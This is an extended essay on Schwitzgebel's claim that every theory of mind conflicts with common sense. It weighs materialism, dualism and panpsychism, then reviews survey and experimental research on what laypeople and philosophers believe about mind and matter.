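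Schwitzgebel called a belief crazy if it conflicts with common sense and the evidence doesn't compel us to accept it. In *The Weirdness of the World* (2024), he expanded the argument but mostly replaced "crazy" with "wild", partly because people have used "crazy" to demean the mentally ill. A belief can stop being wild, as Copernicus's claim that the Earth goes round the Sun did. It was wild until there was good evidence for it, then merely bizarre, and now it is common sense.

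### Why nobody has written a commonsense metaphysics

Schwitzgebel's claim about the mind is part of a larger one about metaphysics, the study of what basically exists. Philosophers tend to start from something nobody would dispute, such as that squashing a clay statue destroys the statue but not the lump of clay. If only the lump survives, the statue and the lump must be two things, so there were two objects in the same place all along. Other philosophers reject this conclusion as absurd, but their own reasoning leads them to another strange one. Schwitzgebel says that in more than thirty years of reading he has never found a broad account of reality that avoids such results. C. D. Broad had written in 1925 that any theory that fitted the facts about perception was certain to shock common sense somewhere.

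Schwitzgebel thinks that even philosophers with a reputation for common sense depart from it when they go into detail. Aristotle warned that his conclusions would astonish people who hadn't studied the subject. G. E. Moore, who published *A Defence of Common Sense* in 1925, abandoned some ordinary opinions in trying to say what we are directly aware of when we see something.

Schwitzgebel thinks the best explanation for the lack of a commonsense theory of mind is that commonsense beliefs contradict one another, so no consistent theory could include them all. He finds two other explanations less convincing. One is that philosophers don't want a commonsense theory because it would be dull or out of date, but he replies that somebody would surely have written one for the few who did want it. The other is that the job is very hard and still unfinished. He thinks this is wishful, since philosophers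 have been trying for centuries and their theories aren't getting any less strange.

The record is some evidence that our ordinary beliefs contradict one another, and not only that they are often wrong, as they are in physics. Schwitzgebel admits that unreliable beliefs need not be contradictory. But if ours were consistent and false, someone could still have worked them into a consistent, false theory, and nobody seems to have done so. This evidence is only as good as his reading of the history, and he asks critics to send him counterexamples. He also argues more directly, by going through the theories of mind and looking for the point at which each becomes hard to believe.

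### Martians, madmen and tyrants

To argue that materialism conflicts with common sense, Schwitzgebel starts from *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980), a paper by the American philosopher David Lewis. Lewis imagined a Martian who reacts to injury as we do but has hydraulics instead of nerves. He also imagined a madman whose pain comes from moderate exercise on an empty stomach and makes him snap his fingers and think hard about mathematics. Most people would say that both could be in pain. But if pain is a particular kind of human brain activity, the Martian can't feel it. If pain is whatever state results from injury and makes a creature protect itself, the madman doesn't feel it, because he has no such state.

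Lewis answered that pain is whatever state normally plays pain's causal role in a given kind of creature. The madman is in pain because he is in the state that plays this role in other human beings, and the Martian is in pain because he is in the state that plays it in other Martians.

This gives the right answer in both cases, but Schwitzgebel draws a strange consequence from it. Suppose a tyrant has a terrible headache, and his brain is in a state that does the job of pain in nearly everyone but the job of a tickle in a small minority. If he kills everyone else outside the minority, the state will normally do the job of a tickle, so his headache will turn into a tickle although nothing in his head has changed. Now suppose most of the species lived on a distant planet and died there. Either the tyrant would feel the difference at once, and so could learn of the deaths faster than light could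 bring the news, or his pain would change without his being able to tell.

A materialist can avoid this by saying that whether a state counts as pain depends on what that state did in the past, for example in the creature's ancestors. But then two people could be physically identical and both screaming, yet only one of them would be in pain.

| What pain is | The Martian | The madman | What is hard to believe |
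|---|---|---|---|
| A kind of human brain activity | No pain | Pain | Creatures built differently can't feel pain |
| Whatever does the job of pain | Pain | No pain | A contraption of beer cans could be in agony |
| Whatever normally does that job now | Pain | Pain | Killing other people could end a headache |
| Whatever normally did that job in the past | Pain | Pain | One of two exactly similar people might feel nothing |

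Schwitzgebel doesn't claim that these are the only options. A materialist could say, for instance, that the Martian feels something unlike our pain that does the same job, which is much easier to accept than saying that he feels nothing. But the materialist still has to explain what makes the Martian's state a feeling, and so faces the same choices. If it is a feeling because of what it consists of, a creature made of something else may feel nothing, and if it is a feeling because of the job it does, the beer cans may feel it too.

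### The conscious United States

Schwitzgebel also argues that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. The country would literally have experiences of its own, in addition to those of its citizens.

Schwitzgebel's argument relies on two imaginary species. Supersquids have brains spread among a thousand tentacles, which they can detach and send far away while the parts communicate by flashes of light. They write books about their dreams. Antheads look like woolly mammoths, but have ten million insects instead of brain cells. They enjoy Shakespeare, though none of the insects understands him. Materialists ought to agree that both species are conscious, since it would be prejudice to insist that a mind needs nerves like ours. So a conscious being can be scattered, and its parts can be animals. Rabbits are conscious too, so it needn't be very intelligent. Schwitzgebel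 concludes that materialists should accept that a scattered, unintelligent thing made of animals could be conscious if it were organised well enough, and he thinks the United States is.

He supports this with arithmetic. A human brain has about a hundred billion nerve cells with about a thousand connections each, which makes a hundred trillion connections. An eye has about a hundred million light-sensitive cells, so three hundred million Americans have at least thirty thousand trillion. Much of what Americans see is the work of other Americans. If we count one three-hundredth of it as information passing between people, we get a hundred trillion connections, as many as in a brain. The country also uses its information to manage its affairs. Its army marches around mountains, its census counts its people, and it quarrels and makes peace with other countries.

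Schwitzgebel admits that the number of connections proves little by itself, since a huge computer download presumably isn't conscious. His examples of intelligent behaviour also have an obvious weakness, because soldiers can see the mountain but no brain cell can. A materialist might therefore propose that a thing isn't conscious if its parts understand what the whole is doing. The philosopher François Kammerer has suggested a more careful principle of this kind. Schwitzgebel replies that you would then lose consciousness if you breathed in a sufficiently tiny person who knew the right things about you, even though your behaviour stayed the same.

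Tononi's rule that only the system with the highest phi is conscious has a similar problem. Suppose that in a group of people, Max has a phi of ten, everyone else has at most eight, and the group as a whole has nine. When Max falls into a dreamless sleep and drops to eight, the group then has the highest phi, so everybody in it loses consciousness. The others keep talking as before and have no way of knowing that Max is asleep.

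Schwitzgebel himself regards a conscious United States as only an open possibility. He says he would welcome a better materialist principle that rules it out, but he thinks there should be some other reason to believe that principle.

### Descartes and Reid

Schwitzgebel thinks dualism also conflicts with common sense, even though many people believe in souls, because dualists can't give a believable account of what the soul does to the body or which creatures have one. The soul must either interfere with brain cells to move the body or leave our decisions with no effect on it. Some dualists say the soul has an influence even though the brain would have done exactly the same without it, but this is at least as hard to understand. Schwitzgebel also finds no believable answer to which creatures have souls, whether only humans, everything, or something in between.

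Descartes held that the soul changes what the brain does. Schwitzgebel finds this odd, but it conflicts mainly with science rather than common sense, because few people have any opinion about what makes a brain cell fire. Descartes went against common sense more when he said that animals feel nothing. He also had trouble explaining why wine and tiredness muddle a soul that can supposedly reason without a body.

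Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, is a better test because he based his philosophy on common sense. He often stayed true to it by not offering a theory. When he did offer one, he attributed immaterial souls to vegetables, though he may not have thought that vegetables were conscious. He also held that matter has no power of its own, so a stone could not hurt a walker's toe, or even hold together, unless something immaterial kept acting on it. Reid knew that ordinary people believe otherwise, and said that their mistake does them no harm.

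### One paragraph on the compromises

Schwitzgebel gives compromise views a single paragraph. He names Kant, Russell and Chalmers, says that he won't enter into detail, and hopes it is fair to say that none of them has a commonsense theory. He gives his reasons only for Chalmers, whose property dualism of 1996 faces both of the dualist's problems. Chalmers tentatively accepted that experiences do nothing, and that even a thermostat may have them. (Schwitzgebel's complaint about views that reject the question is a separate one, that they leave materialists unable even to deny that we have souls.)

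Some other compromise views fall back into the same trouble, such as the view that human minds emerge as something new from a cosmic mind. Chalmers thinks this view gives up the original promise of keeping the best of materialism and dualism without the worst.

But philosophers designed many of the compromises to avoid the dualist's two problems, and some of them succeed. On Russell's 1921 view, the walker's pain can make her hop, and the view needs no sharp line between toads and frogs because it treats having a mind as a matter of degree. It conflicts with common sense about the table instead, as Kant's does about space and time. So we have to examine the compromise views one by one rather than assume that they all inherit the dualist's problems.

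Panpsychists and panprotopsychists share a problem with materialists. Few people will object to the hidden properties that panprotopsychists attribute to electrons, but panprotopsychists must still say which arrangements of those properties make up an experience. If only the arrangements found in human brains do, a Martian with a different kind of brain feels nothing. If any arrangement that plays the right functional role does, a suitably arranged system of beer cans has experiences. Panpsychists have to answer the same question about minds larger than a particle's.

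Panprotopsychists have so far avoided being called bizarre because they haven't said which arrangements of matter make a mind. Schwitzgebel's thesis covers only well-developed theories, so he could protect it by calling every theory that fits common sense undeveloped. He reduces this risk by naming in advance what a theory has to settle, including what the mind does to the body and which things have minds. A panprotopsychist who settled these matters without violating common sense would refute his thesis, but no such theory is known.

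In a note, Schwitzgebel puts his confidence in materialism at about 55 per cent, in dualism and idealism at 5 per cent each, and in compromise and rejection views together at 35 per cent. Given these figures, it is odd that he discusses compromise and rejection views much more briefly than dualism.

### Why none of them compels belief

Schwitzgebel thinks nobody should be much more than 50 per cent confident of materialism or of any of its rivals. One reason is that the experts disagree. Even in a 2009 survey of philosophers at leading English-speaking departments, only 57 per cent accepted or leaned towards physicalism. We can sometimes ignore experts who are ignorant or biased, and perhaps also those whose arguments we have examined completely and found unconvincing. But philosophers of mind are about equally well informed, and they publish hundreds of relevant books and articles every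 year, so nobody can examine all their arguments.

Schwitzgebel compares choosing a theory of mind to betting on horses. Even if you are one of the four best judges at the track and talked to two of the jockeys last night, you ought to worry if the other three judges know things you don't and favour different horses. The comparison is fair, but it also applies to Schwitzgebel. Many materialists are experts who think the evidence for their view is very strong, so he should be less than certain that everyone else ought to be uncertain. He could probably accept this.

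Another reason is that we have no good way to settle the question. J. J. C. Smart, who did much to establish the identity theory, conceded in 1959 that no experiment could distinguish it from the view that we have immaterial souls that do nothing. Smart chose materialism because it was simpler. Schwitzgebel answers that Berkeley's world, which contains only minds and their ideas, is arguably simpler still, and that a world containing nothing but one's own mind is the simplest of all.

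Even materialists can't settle which animals are conscious. Suppose one scientist thinks only mammals and birds are, and another thinks earthworms are too. They could learn everything about a garden snail's nerves and still disagree about whether it feels anything, because they disagree about what nerves have to do to produce a feeling. Schwitzgebel still thinks some theories don't deserve to be taken seriously, such as the theory that people have souls for exactly seventeen minutes on their eighteenth birthday.

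Schwitzgebel's last reason for doubting materialism is that we don't understand the universe well enough to say how the mind fits into it. On some interpretations of quantum mechanics, a conscious observer affects how the observed particles behave. If gravity had been a little stronger or weaker, there would probably have been no complex life. Some people explain why gravity has a strength that allows life by proposing a creator, and others by proposing a vast number of universes with different laws. Schwitzgebel says that since a creator might be immaterial, we can't be sure of materialism.

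This last argument is weaker than the other two. If there were an immaterial creator, not everything would be material, but that would be very little evidence about whether a walker's pain is. As Schwitzgebel notes, some people who believe in God or an afterlife are materialists. The point about quantum mechanics is more relevant, because on those interpretations consciousness has effects that physicists would have to take into account, but most physicists prefer other interpretations.

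If no method can settle the question, one may wonder why philosophers argue about it. Schwitzgebel says he values philosophy most when it shows him possibilities he had overlooked or dismissed too quickly. That is a good reason to invent and explore theories, but less clearly a reason to defend one against all the others, which is how most philosophers spend their time.

### Does strangeness count against a theory?

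In *Panpsychism is crazy, but it's also most probably true*, an essay for the online magazine *Aeon*, Goff (2017) agrees that panpsychism conflicts with common sense but doesn't consider this much of an objection. People once found it just as hard to believe that time slows down at high speeds or that our ancestors were apes. In *The Case For Panpsychism*, Goff concludes that common sense should count for little against a theory that explains enough.

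Critics usually answer that Einstein and Darwin had evidence. Goff replies that scientists don't choose theories on evidence alone. The physicist Hendrik Lorentz had a theory that made the same predictions as special relativity, and physicists preferred Einstein's because it was simpler. Goff thinks panpsychism is likewise the simplest theory of matter, for much the same reason Eddington gave, which is that the only inner nature we know anything about involves experience.

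The Lorentz example is better than it may seem, because his theory kept the ordinary belief that there is always a fact about which of two distant events happened first, and physicists gave that belief up largely because Einstein's theory was simpler. But experiments had already driven Lorentz to the strange idea that moving objects shrink, and the two theories were exact enough to compare, while panpsychists can't yet say what an electron feels or how such feelings add up to ours. Simplicity also led Smart to materialism, so it doesn't clearly favour Goff's panpsychism. And people remember Einstein and Darwin because they were right, but many other ideas that sounded absurd were false.

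Chalmers takes strangeness more seriously. He writes that materialism, dualism, idealism, neutral monism and "none-of-the-above" are all implausible, but that each becomes more probable because one of them must be true. If someone considers the five options separately and gives each a 5 per cent chance, the chances add up to only 25 per cent. They should add up to 100, so each should rise to 20.

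Under this reasoning, strangeness still counts against a theory, but only if the theory is stranger than its rivals. If dualism seemed twice as likely as each of the other four theories at the start, it would still be twice as likely at the end. Universal bizarreness allows some theories to be more bizarre than others, and Schwitzgebel gives common sense some weight in dividing our confidence among them. So a critic can fairly object to panpsychism that electrons surely don't feel anything, but only if the critic also says what they believe instead and how strange that is.

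Moore held that he was more certain he had hands than he could be of the premises of any argument that he didn't. Similarly, a defender of common sense might say that the United States obviously isn't conscious, so if materialism implies that it is, materialism is false. This reasoning is valid, but if Schwitzgebel is right, the same kind of argument would also refute dualism, idealism and all the compromise views. Since these views and materialism can't all be false, some ordinary belief must be false. A follower of Moore can still insist on keeping the beliefs we are surest of, such as that pain makes us pull away and that dogs feel pain, and give up our opinions about nations and Martians.

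### Contradictory, or merely silent?

*Philosophers' folly*, an essay on Schwitzgebel's book, blames philosophy instead of common sense. It argues that our everyday beliefs come from different situations and are true only relative to them. They contradict one another only when a philosopher, too far removed from those situations, puts them side by side and draws long chains of conclusions. Similarly, the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard could derive contradictions from the witchcraft beliefs of the Azande of central Africa, but the Azande had no interest in these contradictions because nothing in their lives forced the beliefs into conflict.

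A walker can say that she hopped because her toe hurt, and hear a doctor explain the same hop by her nerves, without noticing any problem. But some of these questions come up outside philosophy. A cook may wonder whether a lobster feels the boiling water, and a family may have to decide whether a relative who can't respond is in pain. It won't help them to hear that the lobster or the relative feels pain relative to one situation and not to another. Most people also think that whether someone is in pain doesn't depend on the situation we consider them from, so this proposal for avoiding bizarre philosophy also conflicts somewhat with common sense.

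Most people may also have no opinion on many of the matters in dispute. Schwitzgebel's definition of common sense includes beliefs that people hold only implicitly, and he often relies on people's reactions to stories that are new to them. Moore's examples were beliefs that everyone relies on every day, such as that there are physical objects nearby, whereas nobody relies on the belief that a hydraulic Martian could feel pain. Someone who says on first hearing of the Martian that it could feel pain may be guessing, and a theory that contradicts a guess does not thereby offend common sense.

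This objection also weakens the puzzle about which animals have souls. People don't know whether snails do, but a dualist could say that there is a sharp line somewhere and nobody knows where. Schwitzgebel replies that a sharp line ought to go with a big difference in behaviour, and that there isn't one between neighbouring species. His reply is sensible, but it is a philosopher's argument rather than something most people already believe.

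The objection has limits, because people do have opinions about toes, dogs and stones. Descartes's view of animals is bizarre on any definition, and so are epiphenomenalism and Berkeley's view of stones. But a functionalist materialist can agree with nearly everyone about toes, dogs and stones, and only the theory's implications about beer cans and nations surprise people. If people have no settled beliefs about those, universal bizarreness is false as Schwitzgebel states it. Each theory would still have some consequence that people find incredible once somebody explains it to them, which is enough to make it unfair to use such consequences against panpsychists alone. How settled the beliefs are is partly a question for psychologists, and Schwitzgebel admits that their findings about group minds are less clear-cut than he had expected.

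## What people say when asked about mind and matter, 2004 to 2026

Calling a theory of mind bizarre, in Schwitzgebel's sense, means that it conflicts with what most people confidently believe. Philosophers have usually guessed what people believe. Since about 2004, psychologists and a growing number of philosophers have asked people instead, and found ordinary opinion about mind and matter less settled than the guesses implied.

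### Are people natural dualists?

The psychologist Paul Bloom argued in *Descartes' Baby* (2004) that people are natural dualists who, from early childhood, think of minds and bodies as two different kinds of thing. If he is right and people are confident in this belief, most of the compromise views are bizarre, since nearly all of them deny that the mind is a separate thing.

Much of the evidence comes from questions about death. *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs* describes a study that asked more than 10,000 people in 24 countries whether a grandmother who had died could still be hungry or still love someone. People were more likely to say that mental states such as love continue than that bodily states such as hunger do. But many religions teach that the dead still love us, so the answers may reflect religious teaching. Riekki, Lindeman and Lipsanen (2013), in *Conceptions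 about the mind-body problem and their relations to afterlife beliefs*, surveyed 850 people online and found that dualist opinions were closely associated with religious and paranormal beliefs. *The illusion of the mind–body divide is attenuated in males* (2023) argues, however, that teaching can spread dualism but doesn't explain why it appears in so many cultures.

Other researchers have used an imaginary copying machine. In 2012 Bruce Hood and colleagues showed children aged six to eight a flashing machine that seemed to copy a hamster. All the children thought the first hamster knew their names, but about half didn't say the same of the copy. Matthias Forstmann and Pascal Burgmer later told adults a similar story and stressed that the copy was physically identical. The adults rated the copy's mental attributes, such as fear of a laboratory intern, an average of 1.15 points lower than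 the original's on a seven-point scale. Reuter, in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, doubts that this proves much, because the average for the copy was still above the middle of the scale.

The children's answers also have an explanation that doesn't involve souls. Only the first hamster had met the child. Someone who thinks nobody can know a name without having learned it will deny that the copy knows it, and some materialists would agree.

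### Consciousness and digestion

Metzgar, Lombrozo and Graziano (2025), in *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Non-physical Nature of Consciousness*, asked people to judge the same statements about consciousness and digestion, for example that each consists of something physical, or that the right physical parts are enough to produce it. People generally treated digestion as physical but gave mixed answers about consciousness. Those who believed more strongly in an immortal soul were more inclined to call consciousness non-physical.

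The comparison with digestion shows that people weren't just reluctant to call any process in the body physical. If physicalist and non-physicalist opinions are both common, then neither bare materialism nor its denial is bizarre. But it is less clear what people took "consciousness" to mean. Reuter points out that it is hardly an everyday word. In a large database of conversations with children, the children used "hurt" 4,348 times and "conscious" once, when a child was reading a story about a sick rabbit.

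For *Consciousness: In Your Own Words*, Graziano and Christian asked 202 people what consciousness is. 89 per cent described taking something in, such as being aware or knowing, and 33 per cent mentioned choosing or acting. Only 10 per cent said anything mystical, and only 12 people mentioned the brain. Graziano and Christian warn that these answers show what comes to mind first and not what people believe, so someone who didn't mention souls may still believe in them.

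Díaz (2021), in *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?*, asked about pain to avoid the word "consciousness". According to Reuter, 81 per cent of participants thought that activity in a particular part of the brain fully explained the feeling. This is a much more physicalist result, though participants may have been deferring to scientists. Dualist-sounding talk is no better a guide to belief, since people who know that the Earth turns still say that the Sun rises. Uri Maoz and Liad Mudrik found neuroscientists writing sentences such as "The brain decides when you will experience pain", as if the reader were something other than a brain.

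### Mary and the zombies

The psychologist Iris Berent thinks that people are tacit dualists, but that the tendency is weak enough for other habits of thought to override it. Berent's main example is a story by the philosopher Frank Jackson about Mary, a scientist who knows everything about how the brain processes colour but has spent her life in a black and white room. One day she goes out and sees a red rose. Many philosophers think she learns something new, and some conclude that the experience of red is not a physical fact.

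Berent (2023), in *The “Hard Problem of Consciousness” Arises from Human Psychology*, reports five experiments on how ordinary people react. In one, 57 people compared Mary with Susan, an artist with a fine feeling for colour who takes a crash course in the science. They thought that seeing the rose would transform Mary and show up on a brain scan, but that what Susan learned would do neither. In another, with 29 people, Mary saw the rose either normally or too briefly to notice it. People thought that only seeing it normally would transform her and show up on a scan. The more bodily an experience seemed to them, the more they thought it would change her.

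Berent (2024), in *Consciousness isn’t “hard”—it’s human psychology that makes it so!*, concludes that our reactions can't tell us what consciousness is, because it seems separate from the body when we think about zombies but part of the body when we think about Mary. But the experiments don't show that people think Mary's experience is physical. Participants expected it to show up on a brain scan, but so would Chalmers, whose basic laws tie experiences to what happens in the brain. To find out whether people disagree with him, Berent would have to ask them whether there is anything more to seeing red than what the scan shows. The experiments had only 57 and 29 participants, so the results also need repeating.

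In *Zombie Intuitions*, Fischer and Sytsma (2021) suspected that the word "zombie" makes people think of the walking corpses in films, and that this association still influences them after they learn that a philosopher's zombie is different. As they predicted, people answered differently when the story called the creature a "duplicate". This is a good reason to drop the word, but Chalmers can still describe a physical twin and ask whether it must have feelings.

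People aren't sure that an exact physical copy of a person would feel pain. Justin Sytsma and a colleague asked participants to imagine that scientists had made such a copy of them, brain included, and to rate whether it would feel pain when injured. The average rating was 4.25 out of 7. Reuter takes this as fairly strong evidence of dualist thinking, but notes that nobody asked whether the copy would have the same physical features. Some participants may have doubted that the copying would work.

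### Eight positions on one questionnaire

Most earlier questionnaires placed people somewhere on a line from dualism to physicalism, which left no room for a panpsychist. Forstmann and Burgmer, in *The nature of mind scale (NOMS)*, published in December 2025, tried to do better. They wrote fifty statements covering ten positions and asked 206 students at a British university how far they agreed with each, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). By looking at which answers went together, they cut the list to three statements for each of eight positions. They then gave the shorter version to three more groups, of 283, 246 and 339 people, mostly British, and the answers fell into the same eight groups each time. The averages for all 1,074 people were as follows:

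| Position | One of its statements, in brief | Average | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactionism | Mind and body affect each other | 5.00 | 1.10 |
| Non-reductive physicalism | Mental states depend on physical states but don't reduce to them | 4.33 | 1.09 |
| Mystical monism | Everything belongs to one ultimate reality | 4.31 | 1.43 |
| Neutral monism | Something neutral underlies both the mental and the physical | 3.94 | 1.31 |
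| Substance dualism | The mind can outlive the body | 3.67 | 1.42 |
| Reductive physicalism | The mind is just the brain and what it does | 3.45 | 1.32 |
| Panpsychism | Every physical thing is conscious to some degree | 3.28 | 1.66 |
| Idealism | Physical objects exist only in the mind | 2.56 | 1.39 |

If most people confidently denied a position, we would expect its average to be near 1 or 2. Idealism comes closest, but the statements used to measure it describe the version in which the material world is an illusion. An idealist who thinks that stones are real but entirely mental would reject them too.

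An average of 3.28 for panpsychism falls short of confident disbelief. Answers varied more for panpsychism than for any other position, so the average may hide a division. If 55 per cent of people had scored about 1.8 and the rest about 5.1, the average and spread would match the survey's. Panpsychism would then only just count as bizarre, although nearly half of the sample agreed with it. If most people scored 3 or 4, it wouldn't count as bizarre.

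The statements about panpsychism are also stronger than what most panpsychist philosophers believe. Under them, every physical object is conscious, including stones, while Chalmers attributes consciousness only to some kinds of particle. People who agree with the statements may also have something quite different from Chalmers's view in mind. In the third group, those who agreed were more likely to take sentences such as "Earth wants water" literally and to believe that after death the soul joins some cosmic force.

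The average of 3.94 for neutral monism probably means that people had no opinion, since 4 is the natural answer for someone who has never thought about it. The result for mystical monism is more surprising, because the view sounds much like Spinoza's. But people can easily agree that everything belongs to one reality, and few of them would also accept that God fights on both sides of every battle, as Bayle thought Spinoza had to. The questionnaire describes each theory in a sentence, so it doesn't directly test Schwitzgebel's claim, which is about theories worked out in detail.

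It also leaves out some of the theories in dispute. Forstmann and Burgmer at first included statements of epiphenomenalism, but the answers to them didn't form a clear group. There are no statements about property dualism or Russellian monism.

### Agreeing with both sides

Philosophers define interactionism as a kind of substance dualism, which makes it a rival of non-reductive physicalism, yet the average scores for both are above the midpoint. If the scores were normally distributed, about three-quarters of people agreed on balance with interactionism and more than half with non-reductive physicalism, so at least three in ten must have agreed with both. Among the students, those who agreed more with one position also tended to agree more with the other. Students more inclined to idealism were even somewhat more inclined to reductive physicalism, although idealism makes everything mental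 and reductive physicalism makes the mind physical.

Forstmann and Burgmer think people hold flexible systems of belief and accept parts of several positions. If people really believe contradictory things, that would support Schwitzgebel's claim that no consistent theory can fit common sense. But some of the apparent contradictions come from the wording. The interactionism statements say only that mind and body affect each other, and none mentions a soul. A materialist who thinks that a pain is a brain state can agree that it makes the leg move. Davidson held that mental events cause physical ones and that we can't reduce the mental to the physical, so he could have scored high on both without contradicting himself. So the average of 5.00 doesn't show that Descartes's view is popular, and the idea that the mind is a separate thing scored much lower.

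Some people may also have found the statements hard to understand. Philosophers would see little difference between saying that the mind is identical to the brain and saying that mental states reduce entirely to physical states, but in the third group, the answers to these two statements were only weakly related.

Uncertainty could produce the same pattern. People who aren't sure what they think tend to agree mildly with whatever sounds thoughtful. Agreeing with any of the 24 statements counts toward a position, so anyone with this habit would score higher on all eight. To tell uncertainty from contradiction, researchers could ask people how sure they are, or show them two of their answers that conflict and ask whether they want to change one. If someone understood the conflict and kept both answers, that would be much better evidence that common sense contradicts itself.

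### Robots, companies and stones

In 2010 Sytsma and Edouard Machery asked philosophers and other people about a simple robot called Jimmy. In one story, Jimmy picks out a red box from among blue and green ones. In another, the red box gives Jimmy an electric shock, and Jimmy doesn't try to move it again. Other participants read the same stories about a human being. Wyrwa (2022), in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*, gives the average answers, where 1 means "clearly no" and 7 "clearly yes":

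| Question | Other people | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Did the human see red? | 5.98 | 5.90 |
| Did the human feel pain? | 6.15 | 6.44 |
| Did the robot see red? | 5.15 | 3.48 |
| Did the robot feel pain? | 2.54 | 2.02 |

Philosophers count both seeing red and feeling pain as experiences, and they tended to say that the robot did neither. Other people denied only that it felt pain. Sytsma and Machery concluded that most people don't have the philosophers' concept of consciousness. Critics replied that "seeing red" may just mean telling red from other colours, which a robot can obviously do. In a later study, people answered much the same way when asked whether the robot *experienced* red, but Wyrwa thinks that studies like these still don't show whether people have the concept. The results bear on Chalmers's suggestion that a thermostat might have three simple experiences, because people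 who accept that a robot sees red may not find it very strange that a thermostat senses cold, as long as it isn't also said to suffer.

In 2008, Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people how natural it sounds to attribute mental states to a company. "Acme Corporation intends to release a new product" scored 6.3 out of 7, while a sentence about Acme experiencing great joy scored 3.7. Saying that Acme regrets a decision scored 6.1, but saying that it *feels* regret scored 2.8. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people think groups can have plans but not experiences. If so, Schwitzgebel is right that the idea of a conscious United States conflicts with common sense.

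The evidence has since become weaker. Adam Arico pointed out that only some of the sentences specified what the regret or joy was about. In his study, "McDonald's is upset" sounded odd, but "McDonald's is upset about the court's ruling" sounded much better, and adding the word "feeling" made no difference. Reuter mentions a later study with a design like Knobe and Prinz's that got the same result but also found differences between cultures. None of this directly shows whether people believe that companies have minds. Some may have meant only that the people who run McDonald's were upset, and a sentence can sound natural because newspapers are full of similar ones.

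We also know little about what people outside the West think of minds in nature. Berent lists several studies of small-scale societies, but they are mainly about how minds relate to bodies. Forstmann and Burgmer say that their scale needs testing in communities with animist traditions, in which people attribute life or spirit to things such as rivers and rocks. The best-known evidence is much older and comes from the American anthropologist A. Irving Hallowell, who studied the Ojibwe of Manitoba. Their grammar puts stones in the same class as living things. Hallowell once asked an old man whether all the stones around them were alive. The man thought for a long time and said no, but that some were. That doesn't make him a panpsychist, since a panpsychist wouldn't distinguish between stones, and being alive isn't the same as feeling. But he clearly didn't find the question absurd, and Schwitzgebel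 defines common sense in terms of what most people think, including people outside Britain.

### After a psychedelic ceremony

People can also change their minds about panpsychism. *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs* (Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of people before and after a ceremony at which they took a psychedelic drug. One statement in the survey was that mind, consciousness or soul is a basic quality of everything, living or not. Of the 866 people who answered at least once, 122 could be compared before the ceremony, four weeks after it and six months after it. On average, these 122 people moved away from materialism, and the change lasted. It was larger among those who had never taken a psychedelic before. People who had been undecided about panpsychism tended to become believers.

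There was no comparison group of people who attended a ceremony but took nothing, and people who choose to go may be ready to change their outlook. Opinions shifted more in people who felt in emotional harmony with the others there, though this link depended on how readily they usually conformed, so the group may have caused some of the change. Timmermann and colleagues therefore put the same questions to patients in a trial of treatments for depression. The 30 who had therapy with psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, moved away from materialism over six weeks, and the 29 who took an ordinary antidepressant didn't. This makes it more likely that the drug contributed to the change, but the groups were small and patients can usually tell whether they have taken a psychedelic.

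These changes in belief aren't evidence for or against panpsychism, because a drug could cause them by helping people see something true or by impairing their judgement. They do show that some people were undecided beforehand, and so did not confidently deny panpsychism.

### Pains that nobody feels

James's argument against combining minds relied on the premise that a feeling is nothing more than how it feels. Philosophers have generally assumed that ordinary people would agree, at least about pain. In 2020 Reuter and Sytsma asked people about a soldier who is badly injured in battle but feels nothing until the fighting is over. Participants had to choose whether he had a pain during the battle that he didn't feel or had no pain, and 70.2 per cent said he had a pain he didn't feel. In a similar study, 65 per cent thought it possible that someone who felt a pain in her ankle was hallucinating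 it.

Reuter and Sytsma think that most people regard pain as something in the injured part of the body, which we may or may not notice. Other researchers think that "pain" has several meanings and that people's answers depend heavily on the story. Some people, given only two answers to choose from, may have picked the one that acknowledged the soldier's wound. Still, the result suggests that panpsychists could drop James's premise without departing from common sense as much as it seems. It helps Mach and Coleman less, because they allow for qualities like pain that belong to nobody, and the soldier's pain is at least in the soldier.

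Similar studies bear on Kant. Jonathan Cohen and Shaun Nichols described a human and an alien who disagree about whether a ripe tomato is red, and asked whether one of them is right or there is no fact of the matter. Only 47 per cent said one of them is right, compared with 69 per cent when the disagreement was about the shape of a CD. Later researchers criticised the method, and in one of their own studies 72 per cent thought there is a fact about the colour. If Allais is right, Kant held that shape depends on perceivers as colour may. On these figures most people would reject that view, but a large minority would not. Some who chose "no fact of the matter" about the CD may have meant only that it looks round from one side and thin from another.

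### What philosophers say

The clearest survey results for philosophers come from David Bourget and Chalmers, who asked them in 2009 and again in 2020 to choose between physicalism, non-physicalism and "other" as views of the mind. Forstmann and Burgmer point out that 16.4 per cent chose "other" in the first survey, which suggests that many of them thought neither label fitted. A Russellian monist could reasonably choose any of the three.

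Among philosophers surveyed, support for physicalism fell from about 57 per cent in 2009 to about 52 per cent in 2020, and support for non-physicalism rose from about 27 to about 32 per cent. We shouldn't make much of the change, because the second survey covered a wider range of departments, as SelfAwarePatterns' *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021) explains. On a question about consciousness, one of sixty added in 2020, roughly 22 per cent favoured dualism and 7.5 per cent panpsychism.

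These figures show what philosophers think, but not whether studying philosophy led them to think it. Sytsma and Machery suggest that a philosophical education may change people's reactions, which would explain why philosophers were less willing to say that a robot sees red. But people who already have unusual reactions may also be more likely to take up philosophy. Researchers would have to question the same students before and after they study the subject to find out.
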